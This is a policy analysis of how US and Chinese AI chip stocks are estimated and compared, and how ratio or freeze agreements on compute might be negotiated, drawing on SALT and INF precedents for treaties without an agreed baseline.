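Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each sells, which gives about 700,000.

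The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI thinks investigators may have found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling. If all the allegations were true, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would mean a total of 375,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 3 million at 10 percent. No one can observe the rate directly, so Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

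A single court case can change the estimate considerably. Zakaria's simulation initially put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents. After American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers, the estimate rose to 312,000.

Estimates also differ on which chips smugglers prefer. Epoch AI assumes 23 percent more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more smuggled compute, because it thinks a larger share of the chips were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. Measuring smuggled compute therefore requires knowing the types of chips as well as their number.

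Trade records provide limited evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The larger figure comes from China's customs service, which suggests that Beijing is not hiding everything and may know more about the smuggling than Washington does.

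### Rented chips and chips in a warehouse

Chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

The largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It counts as American if the treaty goes by ownership, Chinese if by use, and neither if by location. Among existing sources, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* goes by ownership, its import figures go by location, and ChinaTalk takes use into account. Someone who combined an American total from one dataset with a Chinese total from another could easily count the same chips twice or not at all.

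Cloud companies, many of them American, hold most of the information about rented chips, so Washington could get much of it from them without asking Beijing, an option it never had with Soviet missiles. Zakaria recommends a rule that would require providers to identify their customers.

The H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that the United States began to license for China in January 2026, raises another problem. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. Later that month, AsiaOne's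 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong count as 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 units per 100 American ones. They would raise China's total from 13 to 17, or from 20 to 24 if rented chips are included. No chip in the warehouse was training a model, but a freeze that didn't count them would let China move them to the mainland the day after signing and increase its compute there by about a third.

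### What satellites can count

Satellite images help in assessing the largest sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Analysts judged that one building was in use because its cooling fans appeared to be turning and cars were parked outside.

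The estimate of the number of chips was based on the cooling equipment, company statements and the types of chip available. It also relied on the assumption that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, a figure reported for the wider district. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Counting Soviet silos in photographs gave a maximum number of missiles, because each silo held at most one, but a data centre seen in a photograph could contain many different amounts of compute.

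ChinaTalk estimates that Horinger has less than 3 percent of China's total. Analysts would have to find many such sites, and they would still miss the chips in small server rooms.

### How the unit works

To convert a collection of chips into H100-equivalents, one divides each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, using 8-bit arithmetic, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = sum of (number of chips × peak speed of chip ÷ peak speed of H100)

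An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion such operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as many, so two of them make one H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the older Ascend 910C, which has larger processors, is 0.77 of an H100-equivalent, and that the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export controls, is 0.15.

Peak arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training. During training, a chip processes a lot of text at once, so it can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. When a model answers a question, it writes one small piece of text at a time and must reread its parameters from memory for each one. The processor then spends much of its time waiting, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

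The choice of measure can matter a lot for the Ascend 950DT, a version of Huawei's chip with fast memory. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic on 4-bit numbers but reads memory only twice as fast, so a hundred 950DTs are worth about 15 B300s on arithmetic and 50 on memory speed. Huawei would want a treaty to use memory speed, though it would gain much less on the 950PR, a version with slower memory. A hundred of those are worth about 15 B300s on arithmetic and 20 on memory speed.

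The H20 has the largest effect on the national totals. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million, or from 20 units per 100 to about 29. This assumes that all other chips keep their present values, though an American negotiator would presumably insist on revaluing those too.

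Other changes to the unit would favour the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index by Jason Li that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips must therefore be especially good at running agents, and China has relatively few of them. Epoch AI also thinks that Huawei's chips achieve less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest, because Nvidia's software is far more mature.

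Negotiators could also limit electrical power, which is easier to observe from outside. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, citing Epoch AI's ownership data, puts China's share, measured in gigawatts, at about 11 percent. But Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, needs about 1.6 by Epoch AI's figures. Equal power limits would therefore allow China less compute, so Beijing could object to power as a unit for the same reason Britain objected to counting cruisers by tonnage alone.

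### A ratio of five to one

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and the two governments discuss a ratio of five to one, which would allow China 20. Illustrative estimates of China's present stock are 12 and 30, close to the ends of ChinaTalk's range. The ratio would let China expand its stock by two thirds if it has 12 units, but would require it to give up a third if it has 30.

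The outcome depends on what China has and on what Washington believes it has.

| China has | Washington believes | What China must do | What Washington expects to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | May add 8 | Growth of two thirds |
| 30 | 30 | Cut 10 | A cut of one third |
| 30 | 12 | Cut 10 | Growth of two thirds |
| 12 | 30 | May add 8 | A cut of one third |

If both governments accept the figure of 12, opposition would probably come from American politicians who dislike a treaty that freezes their country's computing power while China's grows. If both accept 30, it would probably come from Beijing, which would have to order Chinese companies to scrap chips while American companies scrapped none. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse, so the cut would be expensive. These disagreements are about terms, so the parties could at least bargain over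 them by changing the ratio.

In the third row, bargaining may not help. Suppose Washington would let China grow by at most half, by the American estimate, and Beijing would give up at most a tenth of what it really has. China's limit must then be no more than 1.5 × 12 = 18 and no less than 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is impossible. In general, with these tolerances, an acceptable limit exists only if

China's own count ÷ American estimate ≤ 1.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.67

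Here the quotient is 2.5. Better intelligence could bring it below 1.67, and so could a narrower treaty. A ratio might be possible if the treaty covered only chips inside China, for which the estimates are closer together.

The last row has the most initial appeal because both governments like the terms. China gets room to grow, and Washington thinks it has won a cut. But when China declares that it has 12 units, American analysts conclude that it is hiding 18 more and expect it to scrap ten. Instead it adds eight and reports that it has reached 20. The analysts now think it has 38, so Washington believes that China, which has complied with every term, has almost twice what the treaty allows.

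With the United States at 14.4 million H100-equivalents, 18 units are about 2.6 million, or the capacity of 32 data centres the size of Horinger. China could argue that nobody could hide so many, much as two CIA analysts argued in 1960 that 500 missile sites would have left traces. But the argument is weaker for chips, because the high estimate consists largely of rented chips outside China and smuggled chips, some of which sellers moved in lots of a few hundred.

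Some in Congress already tend to distrust China. After a classified briefing, Crawford and Mast (2026), in *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, accused China of trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning" through smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology. Remote access is generally legal under current American rules, but the two committee chairmen still call it cheating. They would probably consider a Chinese declaration dishonest if it left out rented chips, even if the treaty did not require China to declare those chips.

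With a generous ratio of ten to three, China would not have to reduce its computing power on either estimate. But if China has 12, it could expand its computing power to two and a half times the present level, and for some time the treaty would limit only the United States.

### A baseline that moves

A freeze avoids the argument over the ratio but requires the parties to agree on a date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. The total stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year is about 8 percent a month.

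If both countries grow at this rate while their diplomats talk, the starting figures change as follows.

| Months of talks | United States | China, if it began at 12 | China, if it began at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 | 126 | 15 | 38 |
| 6 | 158 | 19 | 47 |
| 12 | 250 | 30 | 75 |
| 24 | 625 | 75 | 188 |

If China starts at 12, it has 30 a year later. An estimate a year out of date is therefore as misleading as choosing the wrong one of the two estimates. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and at that rate compute would grow almost tenfold in that time.

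The freeze date matters more to the country with more chips. In the first month, the United States adds 8 units, two thirds of China's total on the low estimate. If the parties agree to freeze at the level on the day of signature, both have a reason to buy chips quickly and prolong the talks, and the United States can buy more. If they choose a date before the talks began and negotiate for a year, the United States must switch off 150 of its 250 units. Most of these would belong to a few companies that had bought them in good faith and would lobby against the treaty.

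SALT I counted submarine missile launchers under construction as well as finished ones. A compute freeze would need a similar rule for chips on order, in transit or in a warehouse. It would also need a rule for replacements. One Nvidia B200 does as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, so a country that replaced its old chips one for one could more than double its compute. The limit would have to apply to H100-equivalents, which brings back the dispute about the unit.

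### Why a chip freeze does not freeze capability

A freeze on total chips would still let both countries train much larger and better models by giving training a larger share of their chips. xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, all of China's chips working together could repeat that run in about eight days on the low estimate of its stock, or three days on the high one. China can't use them all together, because they are scattered and busy with other work, but even a small part of the stock would be enough within a few months.

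Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, so it overstates how fast the cost would keep falling under a freeze. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that efficiency gains will let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's best ones.

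Copying does not require many chips either. A developer can start from a rival's open-weight model, or *distil* a closed one by training a new model on its answers. A limit on the size of a single training run would have the same weakness, though it would not need a baseline.

### What happens to a seven-month lag

A simple model shows how a freeze might affect the average American lead of seven months. Suppose a model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, both countries have equally good algorithms, and each gives training the same share of its compute. If the United States has R times as much compute as China, and the product of compute and efficiency grows G times a year, then

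lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln G

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the leading models has grown about five times a year since 2020. If better algorithms contribute another factor of three, the combined yearly growth factor G is 15. After a freeze, once training has taken up all the chips that other uses can spare, only the factor of three from algorithms remains.

| China's compute per 100 American units | Lag without a freeze | Lag under a freeze |
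|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 months | 23 months |
| 20 | 7 months | 18 months |
| 30 | 5 months | 13 months |

The middle row matches Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, but partly by luck, since the factor of three is an assumption. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, a freeze would still lengthen the lags, from about 7, 5 and 4 months to 11, 8 and 6.

A freeze slows both countries equally. A Chinese developer with a fifth of the compute needs algorithms five times as efficient to match today's best American model, and under a freeze it can no longer make up part of the difference by adding chips. The American lead in capability stays the same size but takes longer to close, because progress is slower.

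Copying works in the other direction. Under a freeze, Chinese developers could learn enough from American models to reach the same capability with much less compute. With China at 20 units and algorithms improving threefold a year, copying would have to save them about 60 percent of the compute to keep the lag from growing beyond seven months, and a larger saving would shorten it. The required saving is about 77 percent if China has 12 units and 43 percent if it has 30. These savings would have to be in addition to whatever copying already saves them.

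Little public evidence shows how large the saving is. American companies could reduce the saving by keeping their best models private, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. I expect a freeze to widen the lag somewhat, measured in months, if the leading models stay private, and to preserve or close it if they do not. Either way, a government that signed a freeze on chips to preserve its present lead would take a considerable risk.

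### Errors in the level and in the trend

The United States leads in total compute under every reasonable choice about what to count. China has about 46 units for every 100 American ones if one takes the high end of ChinaTalk's range, adds the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and counts every H20 as a full H100. It has 8 if one takes the low end for every category and excludes rented chips.

This lead is too large for a common ceiling, which helped in earlier cases because it set the same limit whichever count was right. A ceiling of 100 would let China at least double its compute and would not constrain it for years. A ceiling of 46 would make the United States give up more than half of its chips. Washington would have good reason to reject either ceiling, whichever estimate it believed. A freeze on total chips would also leave room for much larger training runs on both estimates. Only the ratio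 depends heavily on which estimate is right, since a limit of 20 for China would allow growth on one and require a cut on the other.

An error in the trend starts small but compounds. Suppose analysts disagree about whether China's stock of computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as fast as the US stock, or only 1.5. Their forecasts of China's stock differ by a factor of 1.67 after one year and 2.8 after two. Estimates of the present level, 12 or 30, differ by a factor of 2.5, so the trend becomes the larger source of error after about 21 months.

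Forecasts for China differ by more than this. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory, but could reach 11 percent if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes. American export policy could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

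The trend also determines which side should want a freeze. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, and China cannot buy or rent enough foreign chips to make up the difference, China is falling further behind. It would then gain from a freeze, and the United States would have reason to refuse one. If China can catch up, the United States would gain and China would have reason to refuse, as Moscow did in 1964 when it rejected Johnson's freeze because it could build more missiles. Whether China has 12 units or 30 today affects how much each side would gain or lose, but not which side would gain.

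Beijing's conduct suggests that it cares more about the trend. It has left 600,000 H200s in a warehouse while Chinese companies are short of chips, apparently because it would rather have a domestic chip industry later than more compute now. If so, it would probably object less to a low count of its current chips than to a rule that stopped its factories from making more.

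## Claims about the AI lead in US–China talks

The 2026 talks between the United States and China on AI have dealt with dangerous incidents, model testing and human control, which the two sides can discuss without declaring their chips. There are no reports that they are negotiating a ratio or a freeze. American officials and analysts still cite the size of the US lead when they argue about what to offer China, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

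### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. The first two meetings led to trade agreements and a promise to communicate better about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

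Before the Beijing summit, the two governments were reportedly considering a regular dialogue on AI safety. They had tried one in 2024. Chris McGuire recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire led US policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. The two countries did agree in 2024 that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

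The new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first conversation about AI during trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. A few days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement called the technology AI and said "in November 2026".

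Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained what would count as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November exchange to address this in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting and decide what should happen if one of them failed to report. In a 10 November speech, Bessent said he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but neither comparing tests nor reporting incidents commits either country to slow down.

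It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month.

Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit not to let AI launch major military operations without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military operations.

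Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Rented chips make up the largest part of China's compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, so the US was trying to change the balance of compute while it discussed safety with China.

### From the lead to a policy

Bessent wants to talk to China and stay ahead of it. After Shenzhen, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. He also said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Someone this confident of the lead may see little risk in talking, provided the talks do not help China catch up. A channel for reporting incidents would hardly help it do so. Comparing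 test methods might help a little, because a good test can show a developer what to improve. The case for the channel does not depend on the American lead, since a country that was behind would also want to know if its rival had lost control of a model.

McGuire largely agrees about who is ahead but wants the United States to widen its lead first. He estimates that China is eight months behind, as CAISI did in May, and thinks it will refuse any real limit while it believes it can catch up. He proposes tightening export controls until the lead reaches 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it.

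The simple model used earlier for a chip freeze gives a rough check on those numbers. McGuire expects China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If China had only 2 units of compute for every 100 American ones, the model would put it about 17 months behind. But China already has chips. If it starts with 13 units, the estimate without rented chips, and then adds only 2 for every 100 the United States adds, its lag rises from 9 months to 12 after one year and to between 14 and 15 after two, but never reaches 18. This assumes that the American stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Slower progress in algorithms would lengthen these lags, and copying from American models would shorten them. McGuire's 18 months therefore looks possible but optimistic, and 24 looks out of reach with export controls alone.

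The history of arms limitation supports half of McGuire's argument. Moscow rejected Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964, when it was far behind and able to catch up. But it accepted limits on missiles in 1972, after it had passed the United States in land-based missiles, rather than when it was furthest behind. McGuire could answer that Washington had no way to stop the Soviets from building missiles but can keep chips from China.

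He also notes that the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty came only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks made them possible. If so, shared fear mattered more than the nuclear balance, which heavily favoured the United States both before and after the crisis.

A larger difficulty is that Washington would also have to want limits once it was 18 months ahead. A country that is ahead and gaining usually has little reason to accept a freeze, and McGuire himself says China would have little leverage by then. The two countries might still agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, since McGuire thinks both have an interest in that, but the United States would probably have less reason to limit its own lead.

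According to McGuire, Chinese strategists have a matching objection to limits. Leading military writers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. Refusing a freeze on these grounds depends on a forecast that China will catch up if left alone. McGuire is arguing for pressure on Beijing, so he has some reason to choose the Chinese writers most suspicious of arms control.

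Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree with McGuire that China is behind, but they infer that it wants arms control. They think Beijing hopes to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. The two inferences can both be right if they concern different treaties. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American companies would have to obey it as law. McGuire asks whether China would accept limits it had to keep. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which would share technology and set rules. The proposal is some evidence that China likes negotiating about AI, but little evidence of whether it would scrap or forgo any chips.

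Dodge and Hochberg also think that counting and capping AI is a mistake in principle, whoever is ahead. A model that drafts contracts can draft fraudulent emails, and an inspector would see no difference. They say that computing time, model weights and engineers are not suited to inspections or ceilings either. (According to a note at the end, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section with these arguments, based on a conversation with one of the authors.) Their point about a model's uses is strong, but the one about compute is weaker, because they want Washington to deny China chips and cloud access, which would require tracking those chips. They admit that enforcement is leaky now, but improving it would also make it easier to count chips for a treaty.

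In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is close to the common claim that China is too close behind for America to slow down. His argument assumes that guardrails would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones. That may well be true of a domestic law, but an agreement that delayed both countries equally would leave the lead, measured in months, unchanged. The argument therefore counts against a treaty only if China would cheat.

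### What a better estimate would change

The table applies each argument to three possible sizes of the American lead. The entries show what each argument seems to imply, though its proponents might disagree.

| Argument | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 8 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent: talk about safety and stay ahead | Talk | Talk | Talk |
| McGuire: widen the lead, then negotiate | Tighten controls | Tighten controls | Negotiate |
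| Chinese strategists: limits protect the leader | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless catching up looks hopeless |
| Dodge and Hochberg: limits would bind only America | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Trump: guardrails cost leadership | Avoid almost any delay | A short delay is affordable | A long delay is affordable |

Most published estimates of the lead fall between two and eight months, and only Trump's argument depends on where in that range the lead falls. A three-month delay for safety testing would use up almost the entire lead that Raschka measured in December, but would leave five of the eight months that CAISI measured in May. Trump might still refuse a delay in the second case. Berkowitz writes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race, and someone who believes that may want as large a lead as possible.

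McGuire and the Chinese strategists would be more interested in whether China can catch up. A test of today's models cannot show this, because it depends on Chinese factories, smuggling and American export policy over several years. Analysts could reduce the uncertainty by watching Huawei's output, but they would still be making a forecast.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose signing an AI treaty because of concerns about enforcement, which no measurement would resolve. They give the example of Germany after the First World War. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the limits on its forces but lacked the political will to stop it, and the treaty failed. As with SALT II, a third of the Senate could block an AI treaty if it agreed with Dodge and Hochberg.

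### Another missile gap?

The AI gap can be compared with the missile gap, partly because many of those who estimate it have a stake in the result, as the Air Force did in the 1950s. They include CAISI's parent department and the AI companies. Developers' announcements are a modern equivalent of Khrushchev's boasts, although developers usually publish some evidence.

Officials also still have reason to lean towards the worst case, as Garthoff said analysts did in the 1950s. McGuire reasons similarly when he warns that Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest threat to American security. He may be right, but his claim is about what China could do if the gap were smaller, much as the early missile estimates were about what Soviet factories could build.

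The comparison with the missile gap is weaker when it comes to evidence. American analysts waited almost four years for photographs good enough to correct the missile forecasts, whereas anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight Chinese model within days of its release. Unreleased models are harder to check and are the closest equivalent to the launch sites that the U-2 never photographed.

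The errors also differ in size and direction. The top of the CIA's 1957 missile forecast was more than a hundred times the true number, while the disputed estimates of the AI lead differ by a factor of about four, and those of China's compute by a factor of less than three. More importantly, the United States believed it was falling behind in missiles when it was ahead. In AI it is ahead on nearly every published measure, and its officials say so. An exact measure of the lead would therefore probably not change American negotiators' view of which country is ahead.

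In that respect the present is more like 1964, when Johnson proposed his freeze, than 1957. The main difference is that Washington can now slow China by withholding chips. This makes the US lead more durable, but it also gives Beijing reason to see any proposed limit as another export control. Chinese diplomats had evidently made that connection when they used the 2024 safety talks to complain about chip restrictions.

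Claims about a gap also had a more predictable effect in the 1950s than they do in AI. A claim that the Soviets were ahead was an argument for building more American bombers and missiles. In AI, a claim that China is close supports developing faster to stay ahead, while a claim that it is far behind supports McGuire's plan to widen the lead. Correcting an exaggerated estimate of the gap could therefore leave the policy unchanged.

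Finally, people can overlearn the lesson of the missile gap, as Wohlstetter thought American officials did in the 1960s. Someone who dismisses every warning about Chinese AI as a new missile gap could underestimate China in the same way, particularly in chip production, where the important question is how much China will produce in three or four years.

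## Agreements that did without an agreed baseline

The American and Soviet governments signed several agreements while they still disagreed about what weapons one of them had. They wrote a convenient figure into the text, postponed the count until after signing, or chose a rule that needed no count. AI negotiators could try the same methods, but most of them depended on conditions that chips and models do not meet.

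### Write a number into the text

The two sides disagreed about the starting point for the SALT I freeze on submarine missile launchers until the last days. On 17 May 1972 Kissinger (1972) told the American delegation that Moscow was claiming 48 modern missile submarines in service or under construction. Four days later Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, rejected that number and put the total at 41 to 43. At 16 launchers per submarine, the difference was 80 to 112 launchers.

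Washington had caused some of the confusion. In *SALT and New SLBM Intelligence*, written early in 1972, National Security Council staff members Odeen and Sonnenfeldt warned Kissinger that American estimates of Soviet submarines had been too high. Analysts had noticed submarines leaving the shipyards in an unusual order and concluded that construction was speeding up. Later photographs showed that it had slowed while the yards modified the design. By then the inflated figures had reached Moscow through press leaks and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator.

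The figure of 48 also seems to have started as an American forecast. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger said in Moscow on 25 May that it was the number the Soviets would have after replacing their older submarines with modern ones. The Soviet negotiator, Leonid Smirnov, replied that President Nixon had accepted 48 in March as a count of modern submarines alone.

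The protocol set a threshold of 740 launchers instead of using either side's count of submarines. The Soviet Union could exceed 740, up to a maximum of 950, only if each extra launcher replaced an older one. Smith explained the figure in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (1972). The CIA thought the modern Soviet submarines had 608 to 652 launchers. About 100 more on two older classes brought the total to between 708 and 752, and Smith called 740 a "relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the top of that range. It was also close to 741, which is the maximum of 950 minus the 209 old land-based launchers the Soviets could trade in.

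The two governments therefore had to agree only on when replacement would begin. Kissinger told the Soviets that they could go on saying they had 48 submarines. But the two sides still had to settle which submarines the 740 covered. Smirnov agreed to include the older nuclear-powered ones, with about 30 launchers, but not the diesel ones, which had about 70. Kissinger offered to leave the diesel submarines out unless the Soviets put modern missiles on them, and the final protocol adopted that rule.

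Nobody lowered the 740 to allow for the 70 missing launchers. The CIA estimated that the submarines that still counted had between 638 and 682 launchers, which would have let Moscow build another 58 to 102, enough for about four to six submarines, before it had to scrap anything. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that only 516 launchers were operational that October.

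Before the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, his deputy Kenneth Rush, CIA director Richard Helms and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended delay unless the maximum of 950 covered every launcher on every submarine, including the diesel ones, but they did not get this condition.

William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the delegation, took the objections to the Senate in July. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) complained that the agreement approved Soviet superiority and did little to slow the Soviet programme. The administration argued that without the agreement the Soviets would have more than 90 modern submarines in five years, instead of the 62 it allowed. Assuming the current building rate of eight a year, Van Cleave expected 66 to 69. The agreement prevented about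 28 submarines on the administration's forecast, but between four and seven on his. Senator Jackson asked whether officials had adjusted their estimates to defend the agreement. Van Cleave said he had no way of knowing, but did not find the new projections very credible.

The arbitrary figure was acceptable partly because the agreement would last only five years and satellites could monitor the shipyards. Each government could also explain the unequal numbers in its own way. A National Security Council paper predicted that Moscow would count nine British and French submarines along with America's 41, a comparison that Washington refused to accept. Nixon also promised new weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the time says in *The United States and SALT* (1979) that the imbalance worried him but he supported the agreement because of this promise.

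Negotiators could write a similar figure for Chinese computing power, say 4 million H100-equivalents, after which each new chip would have to replace old ones of equal power. This is well above ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million, so Beijing might accept it without revealing its own count. But a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would go from 2.8 million to 4 million in less than five months. The treaty would then depend on whether Washington could see new chips arriving. That would be harder than spotting new submarines, which satellites can observe during years of construction, because a few trucks can carry thousands of chips.

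### Declare and accept

SALT II came with an agreed data base, in which the Soviet Union formally declared its long-range nuclear forces for the first time. The Soviet total was 2,504 (1,398 land-based missile launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers), and the American total was 2,284. To reach the ceiling of 2,250, the Soviets would have had to give up 254 launchers and bombers and the Americans 34.

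The American government could accept these figures without sending inspectors because it had already counted the launchers by satellite. By declaring the figures, the Soviet government gave up a principle of secrecy but revealed few secrets. The declaration also made later disputes easier to settle, since a party that has signed a number cannot easily claim that it meant something else. But it did not answer the treaty's critics in the Senate, who were not disputing the number of launchers.

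A declared inventory of AI chips would look much the same on paper, but outsiders have no comparable count to check it against. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific buildings. It has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but this does not show where they are. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners it cannot name individually.

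An American declaration would also be easier to check than a Chinese one. Most American chips belong to a few large companies that publish accounts, so Beijing could test the American declaration fairly well. Washington could ask Nvidia what it had sold to China legally, but it would have to estimate the smuggled chips and Huawei's output.

China's declaration would reveal how well American export controls work. A low total would encourage Washington to continue them, and a high one would help it find how chips were getting through, especially if the declaration listed them by type. Beijing would be reluctant to admit to several hundred thousand smuggled Nvidia chips, and the smugglers' suppliers might face prosecution. The United States would also have secrets to protect, such as how much computing power its intelligence agencies use.

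A declaration could list national totals for each type of chip without giving addresses. This would hide the location of military sites and some of the companies' plans, but it would also make cheating harder to detect. The declaration would still help settle the unit of comparison and show whether the two governments count rented chips in the same way.

### Declare and inspect

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) went further by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) records the data the two sides exchanged on their missiles, launchers and bases as of 1 November 1987. In 1988 inspectors visited the bases to check the data, in what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls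 baseline inspections.

The main Soviet missile was the truck-mounted SS-20. American intelligence agencies had disagreed about how many there were, because it was much easier to count launchers at a base than spare missiles in storage. The limit was zero whichever estimate was right, but the dispute affected whether Americans would believe that the Soviets had destroyed everything. Harahan reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019) that the Soviets destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, with an American team present. Someone who had believed there were 1,000 missiles could still have suspected that 346 were hidden.

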